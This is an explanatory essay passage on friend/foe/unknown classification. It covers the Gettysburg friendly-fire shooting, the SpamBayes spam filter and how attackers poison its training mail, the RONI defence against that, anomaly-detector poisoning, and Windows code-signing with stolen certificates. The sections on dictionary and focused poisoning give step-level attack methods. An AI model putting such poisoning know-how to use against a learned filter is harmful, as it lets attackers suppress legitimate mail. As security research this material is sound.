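The cruiser's displays showed the two jets as "unknown". Four systems could have helped the crew recognise them as friendly, and The War Zone and Marine Corps Times report that all four had problems that night or shortly before.

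| Source of evidence | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from each friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults: out-of-date replies on the display, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match the tracks shared between ships |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Repeated losses over days and hours, including one of about three hours that evening, and a fault affecting the jets' reports |
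| SPY-1, the ship's main radar | An unbroken track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing |
| E-2D Hawkeye, an airborne radar aircraft | A second view from above | Problems with its radar |

The long Link 16 outage ended just after 9 p.m. GMT, more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot alone explain the mistake. The jets' reports of their own positions were still not getting through properly, which may have mattered more. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that let the cruiser work with other units, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release. The problems affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination.

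These failures took away evidence that the jets were friendly but gave the crew no evidence that they were hostile, so the jets should have stayed in the undecided class. The crew judged them hostile because it had just been fighting off cruise missiles and thought its own aircraft had landed, and because a jet coming in to land on a carrier flies towards the strike group, much as a missile would.

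### A fault the operators did not know about

The crew in the combat information center changed shifts while the jets were on their way back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators were unaware that IFF had malfunctioned. Several other sailors told investigators that the ship had frequently suffered such faults, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. Investigators, as quoted by Marine Corps Times, attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

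A hidden IFF fault makes more friendly aircraft fail to reply, so a missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten friendly jets and two cruise missiles are in the air. If IFF is working, 5 percent of the jets fail to reply, so on average half a jet and both missiles are silent. The probability that a silent object is a missile is then 2/2.5, or 0.8. If a fault blocks 90 percent of the jets' replies, nine jets and two missiles are silent, and the probability falls to 2/11, or about 0.18. A crew that does not know about the fault will still act as if the probability were 0.8.

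The belief that the jets had landed would have made this worse. A crew that trusts its IFF and thinks only one jet is still flying would calculate the probability that a contact is a foe as 2/2.05, or just under 0.976. The system in the first section's main example attacks above 0.975, even when waiting does little harm. If both beliefs are false, the crew can be nearly certain that a contact is a foe when it is probably a friend.

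If the operators had known that IFF had failed, they could have ignored the missing replies and checked another way, such as by calling the jets on the radio or asking the carrier which aircraft were still out. These checks take time, which is scarce under missile attack. But the operators had no reason even to start them while they thought IFF had already shown whether the jets were friendly.

An intermittent fault is harder to notice than a complete loss of replies. Some aircraft still show as friends, so the system appears to work, and any aircraft that does not show as a friend looks suspicious.

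### One minute between missiles

The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile leave the cruiser. At first they thought it was aimed at a Houthi drone they had been looking for. Then it changed course towards them. The pilot later recalled that just after his parachute opened, he heard a loud pop, which he took to be the missile's warhead.

The second jet had refuelled from the first shortly before and was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and both men prepared to eject but waited a moment. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shaking the jet.

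The cruiser launched both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitors the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone also reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

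According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult because he had about a minute to do it. Most of the five-minute delay came after the second launch, so the delay cannot have caused that shot, but it did leave other aircraft in danger for longer.

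Such a delay was more dangerous because strike groups usually operate under "command by negation". A subordinate such as the air-defence commander acts on his own authority, including when he fires, unless the admiral or his watch captain vetoes the action.

### A reply that may have been lost

A much earlier account, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (early 2025), suggests that the *Gettysburg* had correctly identified one of the jets before firing at it. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it while the investigation was still under way and relied on unnamed sources.

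According to Eyer, the sequence was as follows:

1. At least one operator received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet.
2. The ship prepared for its helicopter to land and shut down a large part of its radar coverage to avoid harming the helicopter.
3. The ship lost track of the jet.
4. After the landing, the radar detected the jet again as a new contact.
5. The crew labelled the new contact a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile.

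If this account is right, the ship's own routine reset the label. The case resembles that of the aircraft that flies behind a mountain in the first section, except that the lost evidence here pointed to a friend. The investigation confirms the helicopter landing and the reduced radar coverage, but the Navy's public summary does not mention a friendly reply. The claim is plausible because an intermittent fault would let some replies through, but it rests on Eyer's unnamed sources.

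Eyer also describes a safeguard that should have prevented the shot. The missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a correct Mode 5 reply. This check uses the same kind of evidence as the original label, so if the replies do not get through, operators have one less reason to call the aircraft friendly and the check will not stop the launch.

Eyer traces much of the trouble to one computer program, which connected IFF to the rest of the ship's combat system. IFF replies, the jets' own position reports, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions all tended to get stuck in it. He says an operator had recognised the jet from its emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. He writes that the Navy's engineers had known since 2021 that identifications from emissions could get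 stuck, and that nobody had told the ship's crew about the program's faults.

If he is right, the three sources looked independent but shared a weak point. An operator who took their missing messages as three separate signs of an enemy would have been counting one fault three times.

### The captain and the equipment

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong in light of all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. He had lost his grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. But they thought he could have understood the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency, and addressed them beforehand.

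The IFF faults had been recurring for weeks, and it was part of the captain's job to make sure that each new watch knew about them. If nobody on watch knew that IFF had failed, it seems harsh to blame him for believing his display, but his more important failure may therefore have come before the jets appeared.

The investigation also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Eyer had described one attempt, in which a woman announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly but did not repeat it insistently enough to be heard. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticised sailors throughout the chain of command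 for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total risk.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. That statement makes sense only if "mechanical" excludes software and electronic faults.

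It is also unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) announced that another captain had relieved him on 30 January 2025, after he had spent almost two years in command. The Navy uses "relieved" for both dismissals and ordinary handovers, and The Washington Times describes the change as the end of a standard two-year tour. Officials said they had held people accountable but refused to say how.

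### A fault across the fleet

The IFF fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem had turned up "across the board" and that engineers were working through software fixes, which suggests that the work was still unfinished a year after the shooting. The Navy had spent over $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in the ships' Aegis systems, a sum that covers more than IFF.

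More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same software fault, it seldom led to a shooting by itself, since Business Insider calls this the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. On the *Gettysburg*, the fault coincided with an unfamiliar plan, a new watch and a radar gap. Fixing the software removes the fault, but later crews may still face the other three conditions.

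The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025) reports that senior officers had already drawn early lessons in January 2025, while the reviews were still going on. These were mostly about moving data faster between ships and shore, and training aviators and ships' crews together. Training together could have shown the cruiser's crew what a normal return to the carrier looked like. It would have helped less with a fault that nobody reported, unless instructors also switched off a sensor without warning and timed how long the crew took to notice.

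### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026 (1 March in Washington), the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, apparently to friendly fire. Press reports attributed the shooting to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but this is not an official finding. Even if the reports are correct, they don't explain why the pilot thought the jets were hostile.

The likely explanations would depend on the type of shooter. A missile battery on the ground relies on its radar, its IFF and information from its headquarters. A fighter pilot has similar aids, but can sometimes fly close enough to look at the other aircraft.

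If one pilot shot down all three F-15Es, the first may have been misidentified and its label then applied to the other two. If several shooters made the same mistake separately, a common cause would be more likely, such as a wrong label from a shared command centre or IFF keys that did not match between the two air forces. The number of aircraft lost does not favour any of these explanations, which need to be checked against recordings.

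### Two drones

In February 2024, ten months before the *Gettysburg* shooting, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea. The Maritime Executive reports that the crew could not identify the drone and concluded that it was a threat. It says both missiles missed because of an unspecified technical error, which Business Insider attributes to the ship's radar. Michael Stempfle, a spokesman for the German defence ministry, said it became clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile.

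The *Hessen*'s crew, much like the *Gettysburg*'s, went from "unknown" to "threat" without positive identification. The drone survived because of a malfunction. Counting losses therefore understates how often such labels go wrong. In these two incidents, crews treated four friendly aircraft as possible targets, but only one, a Super Hornet, was lost.

The opposite mistake may have occurred on 28 January 2024, when a hostile drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Early reports said that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. If so, the attackers did not need to forge anything. Defenders are more likely to mistake a hostile drone for a friendly one when a friendly one is due, just as the belief that all the jets had landed made the Super Hornets easier to mistake for enemies.

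Early reports are weak evidence for this, as those about the *Vincennes* and the Tornado showed. A simpler possibility is that the defenders at Tower 22 did not detect the drone in time to label it. They would then need better radar, whereas if they mistook the drone for one of their own, they would need a better way to recognise returning drones.

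## A spam filter with three verdicts and a poisoned memory

SpamBayes is a free email filter that volunteers developed from 2002 onwards. It labels each message ham (wanted mail), spam or unsure. Engineers wrote Patriot's rule for recognising missiles without any input from the enemy, but SpamBayes learns its rules from its user's past mail, much of which comes from spammers. A spammer can therefore change how the filter labels messages from other people.

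### How the filter scores a word

Users train SpamBayes on messages they have already sorted into ham and spam. The program splits each message into tokens. Most are words, but some are pieces of web addresses or of the header, the lines that record a message's sender, date and route. For each token, the program stores how many ham messages and how many spam messages contained it.

Robinson set out most of the mathematics in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003). Let b be the share of spam messages that contain a word and g the share of ham messages that do. The word's raw score is p = b/(b + g). A word that appears in 4 percent of spam and 1 percent of ham scores 0.8.

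This formula treats every mailbox as if half its messages were spam, whatever the true figure. Robinson wanted a message's score to depend on its own words and not on how much spam its recipient gets. An air-defence crew that judged silent aircraft this way would ignore how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

Rare words need a correction. A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, has a raw score of 1, although one message is very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral starting value:

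f = (s·x + n·p)/(s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the assumed score for a word that appears in none of them, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A new word then scores 0.5, a word found only in one spam message scores 0.75, and a word found only in ten spam messages scores about 0.95.

### From word scores to a label

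SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, because they say little either way. From the rest it takes up to 150, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate tests. The method starts from the assumption that the scores are random and unrelated, and measures how unlikely the actual scores would then be. For n words, the calculation goes like this:

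1. Multiply the n scores together to get P. Words typical of ham make P very small.
2. Let m = −ln P, and calculate Q = P × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!). This is the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product as small as P.
3. Let H = 1 − Q. A value near 1 is strong evidence of ham.
4. Repeat the first three steps with 1 − f in place of each f. Call the result S. A value near 1 is strong evidence of spam.
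5. The message's score is I = (1 + S − H)/2, which runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam.

The sum in step 2 is a shortcut from the program's code, which *Understanding Classifier Code* (Eloff, 2004) quotes line by line. Robinson defines H and S to run in the opposite direction but arrives at the same I. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure. The project's FAQ (SpamBayes, 2009) gives the lower cut-off as 0.2.

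Suppose a town council has trained SpamBayes on 500 ham and 500 spam messages, and a builder writes, "Our offer for the bridge tender follows Thursday." Four of the words score outside the neutral range.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| tender | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Thursday | 7 | 2 | 0.25 |
| offer | 2 | 7 | 0.75 |

The product of the scores is 0.00234, so m is 6.06. The sum in brackets is 62.4, which makes Q about 0.15 and H about 0.85. The reversed scores (0.9, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.25) have a product of 0.148, which makes Q about 0.87 and S about 0.13. The message's score is (1 + 0.13 − 0.85)/2 = 0.14, which is just low enough for SpamBayes to label it ham.

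Real messages usually contain more evidence. One that a developer analysed in *Mozilla SpamBayes "porting"* had 131 usable tokens. With S at 0.67 and H at 0.03, it scored 0.82, which falls in the unsure range.

### What puts a message in the middle

A score near 0.5 can mean either that H and S are both near 0, because the message resembles nothing in the training mail, or that both are near 1, because it closely resembles both ham and spam. These are the novel and ambiguous cases from the first section. Robinson's example of an ambiguous message is a spam that one friend forwards to another in a conversation about spam. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* gives the example of the first advertising email from a company the user does business with.

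The project's first scoring scheme handled such messages badly. It gave nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1, and some of its confident labels were wrong. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, wrote that Fisher's method turned these "spectacular failures" into "solid Unsures". According to the project, people usually agreed that the unsure messages were hard to classify.

However, the score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such messages are spam, and users have to find good cut-offs by testing. This is because the method starts by assuming that words occur independently, while in real messages they are related. For example, an email that mentions Python is more likely to come from a friend who programs in it. Robinson accepts that the assumption is false and uses it only as a hypothesis that the evidence can reject.

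A test in Popiel (2002), *defaults vs. chi-square*, assigned a cost of $10 to each legitimate message labelled spam, $1 to each missed spam and 20 cents to each unsure message. If the score were a probability, the first section's rule would put the cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.98. The best cut-offs in the test were 0.03 and about 0.9, which left 60 of roughly 4,000 messages unsure.

Some email programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, and others move them to a separate folder. In *ham/unsure/spam split*, Montanaro (2003) described keeping an unsure mailbox and training the filter on everything in it. This is a sensible way to learn from hard cases, but it also lets a message influence the filter simply by being hard to classify.

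### An attack on all good mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested what happens when some of a filter's training mail comes from an attacker. They used a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on messages from the energy company Enron with spam added. They drew mailboxes of up to 10,000 messages from it, usually half of them spam. They trained the filter on nine tenths of a mailbox and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until every message had been used for testing.

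The attacker in these experiments could write the body of an email but had little control over its header. The user always labelled the attack emails spam, which was correct because they were unsolicited, so checking the training mail for wrong labels would have found nothing.

In the general attack, called a dictionary attack, each email contained a huge list of ordinary words. After learning from these emails, the filter treated the words as signs of spam wherever they appeared. When 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the training mail, each contained 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups, SpamBayes labelled 36 percent of ham as unsure or spam. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. In later runs by the same group, the dictionary affected 18 percent of ham, while a simulated attack with every possible word affected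 96 percent.

To see how the scores change in the council's mailbox, suppose the attack emails contain all four of the builder's words and the filter learns from them before his message arrives.

| Attack emails among about 1,000 messages | Score of the builder's message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | ham |
| 1 | 0.34 | unsure |
| 10 | 0.88 | unsure |
| 20 | 0.96 | spam |

A single email is enough here because the message has only four useful words and two of them are rare. "Bridge" had appeared in four ham messages and no spam, so one spam message containing it raises its score from 0.10 to 0.25. The verdict on a longer message with many common words would be harder to change.

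The 1 percent figure understates the attack's size. When attack emails made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. A limit on message size would have caught these emails, but Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to it.

The experiments are now dated, and the rates apply to one program that judged mail by its tokens alone. SpamAssassin, another filter of the time, used a similar learning method for only part of its decision, so the same emails would probably have harmed it less.

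### An attack on one expected message

The second attack, which Nelson and colleagues called a focused attack, targeted a single message that the victim was likely to receive. In their example, a company wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer, so it sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. The customer's filter then learns to associate those words with spam.

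The researchers picked 20 ham messages as targets and varied how many of each target's words the attacker guessed. With 300 attack emails and 30 percent of the words guessed, the label changed for 60 percent of the targets. The paper describes 300 emails as 16 percent of the original training mail, but the mailbox held 5,000 messages, so the correct figure is 6 percent.

A partial guess works because the spam scores of the guessed words rise much more than those of the other words fall. Suppose a word has appeared in 5 of 2,500 ham messages and in no spam, and 300 attack emails containing it join 2,500 ordinary spam messages. Its score rises from 0.08 to 0.98. A neutral word that the attacker did not guess falls only from 0.50 to about 0.47, because it now appears in a slightly smaller share of the spam.

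With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, 32 percent of the targets became unsure or spam. When the group later repeated the experiment with 10,000-message mailboxes, about the same number of attack emails affected more than 90 percent of the targets. The later runs used only targets with more than 100 tokens and gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's words. In the earlier runs, chance determined whether the attacker guessed each word. The attack works, but its success rate depends heavily on choices like these.

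### Why "unsure" is enough for the attacker

A filter saves its user work by marking some messages as safe to read and others as safe to ignore. The user still has to open an unsure message and decide, so a filter that labelled everything unsure would save no time. Nelson and colleagues therefore treated ham labelled unsure as nearly as bad as ham labelled spam.

Suppose the council receives 50 good messages a day, and the filter sends 36 percent of them to the unsure or spam folder. Staff then have to search those folders for 18 good messages every day, without knowing which ones are missing. If they give up and switch the filter off, they see all the spam, which is what the spammer wanted.

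The focused attack may work as well by delaying a message as by deleting it. If bids are due on Friday and a clerk doesn't check the unsure folder until Monday, the builder loses the contract even though the filter never labelled his message spam.

The researchers did not study any users, so the claim that the general attack made SpamBayes unusable is partly a judgement about people's patience. The attack had little effect on how the filter labelled spam. Someone who read the unsure folder along with the inbox would still have avoided most spam, but would probably have missed any good messages sent to the spam folder, which most people seldom open.

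### Two defences and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures the effect of each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on 20 existing messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares how well the two classify 50 other messages. The defender repeats this with five different samples and discards the new message if it worsens classification too much on average.

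RONI caught every dictionary-attack email in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of ham messages the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The gap was clear, but the test was small, and ordinary spam also noticeably harmed a filter trained on only 20 messages.

This defence needs extra computing, since checking 10,000 new messages would take at least 50,000 small training runs. It also needs a stock of messages that the defender can trust. If that stock already contains attack emails, the comparison starts from a damaged filter.

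More seriously, RONI did not detect the focused attack. It measures harm only to messages the defender already has, so it misses harm to a message that has not yet arrived. The builder's competitor could get its emails past the test because nothing in the council's past mail resembles the bid.

On the project's mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. A person might well notice an email with 90,000 unconnected words, but would have little reason to distrust a short advertisement that mentioned a local builder.

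The second defence moved the cut-offs. An attack that raises the scores of all messages may still leave most spam above most ham, so new cut-offs might separate them again. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the mail and scored the other half. For each possible cut-off, they counted the spam below it and the ham above it. They set the lower cut-off where spam made up 5 or 10 percent of these misplaced messages, and the upper one where it made up 95 or 90 percent.

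With the new cut-offs, the filter never labelled ham as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 percent of the training mail, so users had to sort the spam themselves. One likely reason is that spam already scored close to 1 and could not go much higher, so the attack pushed ham up into the same narrow range.

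### An attacker who knows the defence

RONI did well against dictionary emails whose author had not planned for it. To study an attacker who does plan, researchers treat the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning method, and the attacker then chooses some of the training data and some of the messages the trained filter must label. The outcome is the total loss from the filter's errors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) formalised both sides' losses, using SpamBayes as an example. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had earlier modelled a classifier's best strategy against an opponent who also plays as well as possible.

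RONI misses the focused attack, so a competitor who wants to block one bid can still use it. But a spammer who wants people to switch off their filters has lost his easiest method and needs to find another.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on learning methods in general. If an attacker controls a share β of the training examples, he can prevent a method from reliably achieving an error rate of ε whenever β is at least ε/(1 + ε). If β is 1 percent, no method can guarantee an error rate of about 1 percent or less. With the same share, the attack on SpamBayes affected 36 percent of ham, or 18 percent of all mail if half of it is ham. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from how this filter learns, not from a limit that every filter faces. The comparison is rough because the proof assumes that ordinary examples keep coming from the same source, while real mail changes.

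Other models repeat the game many times. The defender runs several filters, combines their labels in a weighted vote, and gives more weight to the filters that turn out to be right. With a good weighting rule, the combined filter does almost as well in the long run as the best single one, even if the attacker chooses the messages. This helps if the filters have different weaknesses, but if all of them were trained on the same poisoned mail, even the best one may be poor.

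### Changing what counts as normal, a little at a time

The attacks so far turn good messages into false foes or forced unknowns. Poisoning can also create false friends, if the attacker gets his own messages into the training mail as ham. The Berkeley researchers later tested this with emails that had harmless text but headers typical of spam, assuming that some users would accept them as ham. When these emails made up about 1 percent of the training mail, SpamBayes labelled more than 80 percent of the spam with similar headers as ham or unsure, up from about 10 percent.

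In 2009 Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and colleagues studied a similar problem in anomaly detectors for computer networks. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. These detectors identified the main patterns in how traffic rises and falls, and treated what was left over as suspicious. An attacker who planned to flood part of a network could first add irregular traffic there, so that large swings became part of the normal pattern. A version of the method less sensitive to extreme data reduced the effect considerably.

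If the detector retrains regularly, the attacker can do this in small steps. Suppose traffic normally peaks at 100 units and the detector raises an alarm at anything more than 20 percent above the previous week's peak. A burst of 200 would set off the alarm. But if the attacker sends 119 units in the first week, the limit rises to about 143. He sends 141 in the second week and 168 in the third, which raises the limit to about 202. In the fourth week he can send the burst of 200 without setting off the alarm.

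SpamBayes only adds up counts, so 100 attack emails spread over ten weeks change its word scores exactly as much as 100 sent in one day. The slow attack is harder for a person to spot, but it doesn't make the filter easier to manipulate.

### Starting again from clean mail

A user whose filter has gone wrong can delete the training file and start again. This label reset by the defender removes everything the filter learned from both the attacker and the user. Every word goes back to 0.5, so every message scores 0.5 and the filter labels everything unsure. For a short time, the reset has the effect the attacker wanted. Each sender has to earn a friendly label again, as aircraft do after a change of IFF key.

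SpamBayes recommends starting with 10 to 20 messages of each kind, and reports that the filter gets most labels right after about 20 of each. The filter relearns common words quickly but rare ones slowly. In the council's mailbox, "bridge" appeared in 4 of 500 ham messages, so 20 new ham messages would probably not contain it. The builder's bid depends on such words, so the filter may keep labelling it "unsure" for months after ordinary mail is back to normal.

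The user could retrain on mail from before the attack, but mail changes over time. Several early testers trained SpamBayes on current spam and old ham, and it quickly learned that any message dated 2001 was ham. Restoring a backup of the training file avoids this mistake, because its ham and spam come from the same period, but it loses everything the filter has learned since. The user also has to know when the attack began, which is hardest to tell when the attack was slow.

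If the user can identify the attack emails, subtracting them from the filter's counts takes less work. The scores depend only on those counts, so this puts the filter exactly where it would have been without the emails. But it requires a copy of each one, and the SpamBayes project tells users they don't need to keep a message once the filter has learned from it. Even a clean filter will become poisoned again if the attacker keeps sending emails and the user keeps training on whatever arrives.

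## Software judged known good, known bad or unknown

Windows and many antivirus products decide whether to run a program by classifying it as known good, known bad or unknown. They have to decide as soon as a user opens the program, and malware (malicious software) can do its damage within seconds. An email filter has more time, because it can leave a doubtful message in a folder until somebody reads it.

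### Four kinds of evidence

The oldest method is to keep lists. A block list identifies known malware, and an allow list identifies files that the computer may run. To look up a file, the computer calculates its hash, a number that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common way to calculate hashes, produces numbers so large that two different files practically never share one. Antivirus companies also list stretches of code typical of a virus. One pattern can detect many variants, but it can also match a harmless file by accident.

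A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The developer holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to calculate a signature from the file's hash. A certificate authority, a company that checks developers' identities, issues a certificate linking the developer's name to a matching public key. Windows can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a correct IFF reply, the signature proves that someone had the key but doesn't show what they intend.

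A file's reputation comes from its history, such as how many computers have run it without trouble. SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns people about unfamiliar downloads, attaches reputation to a file's hash, its signing certificate, or both, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024).

A learned score comes from a model trained on large collections of good and bad files. The model uses features such as a file's structure and the text inside it to estimate whether the file is malicious. It can score a file that no one has seen before, without help from the developer.

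### One new file in Smart App Control

Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, combines several of these. Suppose a volunteer at a food bank writes a small program that prints address labels. She doesn't sign it, and nobody else has ever run it. A colleague downloads it and opens it. Microsoft's *What is Smart App Control* sets out what happens next:

1. Windows asks Microsoft's cloud service whether it can make a confident prediction about the file.
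2. If the service predicts that the file is safe, Windows runs it.
3. If the service judges it malicious or potentially unwanted, Windows blocks it.
4. If the service can make no confident prediction, Windows looks for a valid signature.
5. With a valid signature, the file runs. Without one, Windows treats it as untrusted and blocks it.

The service has no record of the label-printing program and probably gives no verdict, so the decision depends on the signature. The program has none and does not start. If the volunteer had signed it with a certificate from an authority that Microsoft recognises, it would have run, although the service would have had no more information about what the program does.

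In this sequence, a signature matters only when the service has no verdict on the file. But according to one sentence in Microsoft's guidance for developers, Smart App Control blocks files identified as unsafe unless they carry a recognised signature, which would let a signature override a verdict of unsafe. The same guidance lists malware among what is blocked by default, so the sentence may be loosely worded. The difference is important because attackers can obtain signatures too.

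The check also covers the files that a program loads after it starts. Microsoft compares this to checking a guest whom a trusted visitor brings into a secure area. If a developer signs the main program but forgets to sign one component, part of the program may therefore fail.

Smart App Control can start in an evaluation mode, observing the computer without blocking anything. If it would interrupt the user too often, as it might with a software developer, it switches itself off. Otherwise it moves to enforcement mode and begins to block.

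### Block, allow or isolate

Traditional antivirus software allows unknown files and stops only what it recognises as bad. Smart App Control blocks unknown files that have no valid signature. SmartScreen shows a warning that the user can override. Another option is to run the file in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it away from the user's documents and the rest of the system.

The best default depends on who is using the computer. Suppose that blocking an honest program costs 1 unit, running a malicious one costs 100, and isolating any program costs 0.3 in lost time and features. Suppose also that 2 percent of the unknown files on an office worker's computer are malicious, but only 0.01 percent of those on a programmer's, because he has just written nearly all of them himself. The expected costs per file are:

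| User | Block | Allow | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Programmer | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Without a sandbox, the office worker should block unknown files and the programmer should allow them. This is a good reason for Smart App Control to switch itself off on a programmer's computer, though he then has less protection if he downloads something hostile.

Isolation looks best for the office worker, but the figure of 0.3 is generous. The label-printing program needs a printer and a list of addresses, and a sandbox that provides both is a weaker barrier. Somebody must also decide when to let the program out. *Dismantling Smart App Control*, a 2024 study of reputation systems by the security company Elastic, points out that hostile code can stay inactive until a certain date or until it is on the right kind of computer. An hour without suspicious behaviour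 in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

### Stuxnet and the stolen certificates

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Its makers designed it to sabotage industrial equipment, most likely in Iran. Part of it was a driver, a file that Windows loads into its own core, and from early 2010 the driver carried a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese maker of computer chips. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* gives the dates:

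| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Earliest known sample, with no signed driver |
| 25 January 2010 | Attackers sign a driver with Realtek's certificate |
| 17 June 2010 | The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reports the worm |
| 16 July 2010 | Verisign, the certificate authority, revokes Realtek's certificate |
| 17 July 2010 | The antivirus company ESET finds a driver signed with a certificate from JMicron, another Taiwanese firm |
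| 22 July 2010 | Verisign revokes JMicron's certificate |

The signatures were mathematically correct, but they falsely implied that Realtek and JMicron had made the files. ESET's *Why steal digital certificates* (2010) explains that the attackers had made sure Windows would install the driver without warning and anybody who inspected the certificate would see nothing suspicious. JMicron had used the same certificate for its genuine drivers, according to ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010).

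Nobody has established how the attackers got the keys. The two companies had offices close together, so Symantec suggested that somebody might have entered both buildings. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, mentions an insider or a data-stealing program called Zeus as possibilities. ESET doubted that Zeus was involved because it was associated with banking fraud and was probably used to steal website certificates, which are a different kind.

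Revoking the certificates did less than many users probably expected. Kaspersky warned that Windows would still load Stuxnet's signed drivers without alerting the user, and that revocation only prevented the attackers from signing more. A few days earlier, Securelist had argued that recalling a certificate from a company as large as Realtek wasn't feasible, because so much of its software would stop working. Verisign could revoke it because files already signed remained valid, which kept both Realtek's software and Stuxnet's drivers working. By contrast, when an air force changes its IFF keys, every aircraft has to authenticate again.

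It is hard to tell how much the signatures helped Stuxnet spread. A signed variant from March 2010 accounted for 69 percent of the roughly 12,000 infections Symantec traced, far more than the unsigned 2009 version. But the 2010 variant also exploited a new flaw in Windows to copy itself, and few samples of the earlier version survived.

According to Elastic, some attackers have bought certificates instead of stealing them, by impersonating businesses. These include the kind that requires extra proof of identity. The group behind the SolarMarker malware family has used more than 100 certificates. If Smart App Control's cloud service can't make a prediction about a piece of malware, a bought certificate is enough to let the malware run.

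A more serious weakness came to light in October 2026 at the certificate authority eMudhra. A thief with an authority's key can issue certificates in other companies' names, rather than pose only as one company, as a thief with Realtek's key could. TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11, Microsoft revoca 7 certificati eMudhra compromessi* (2026) reports that eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities, which issue certificates on its behalf, had private keys with values below 256. These were easy to guess, because a private key should be a random number from an enormous range. Two of the eight authorities were for signing code, and Punto Informatico's *Windows 11* explains that anyone with their keys could have made infected software appear to come from a trusted developer.

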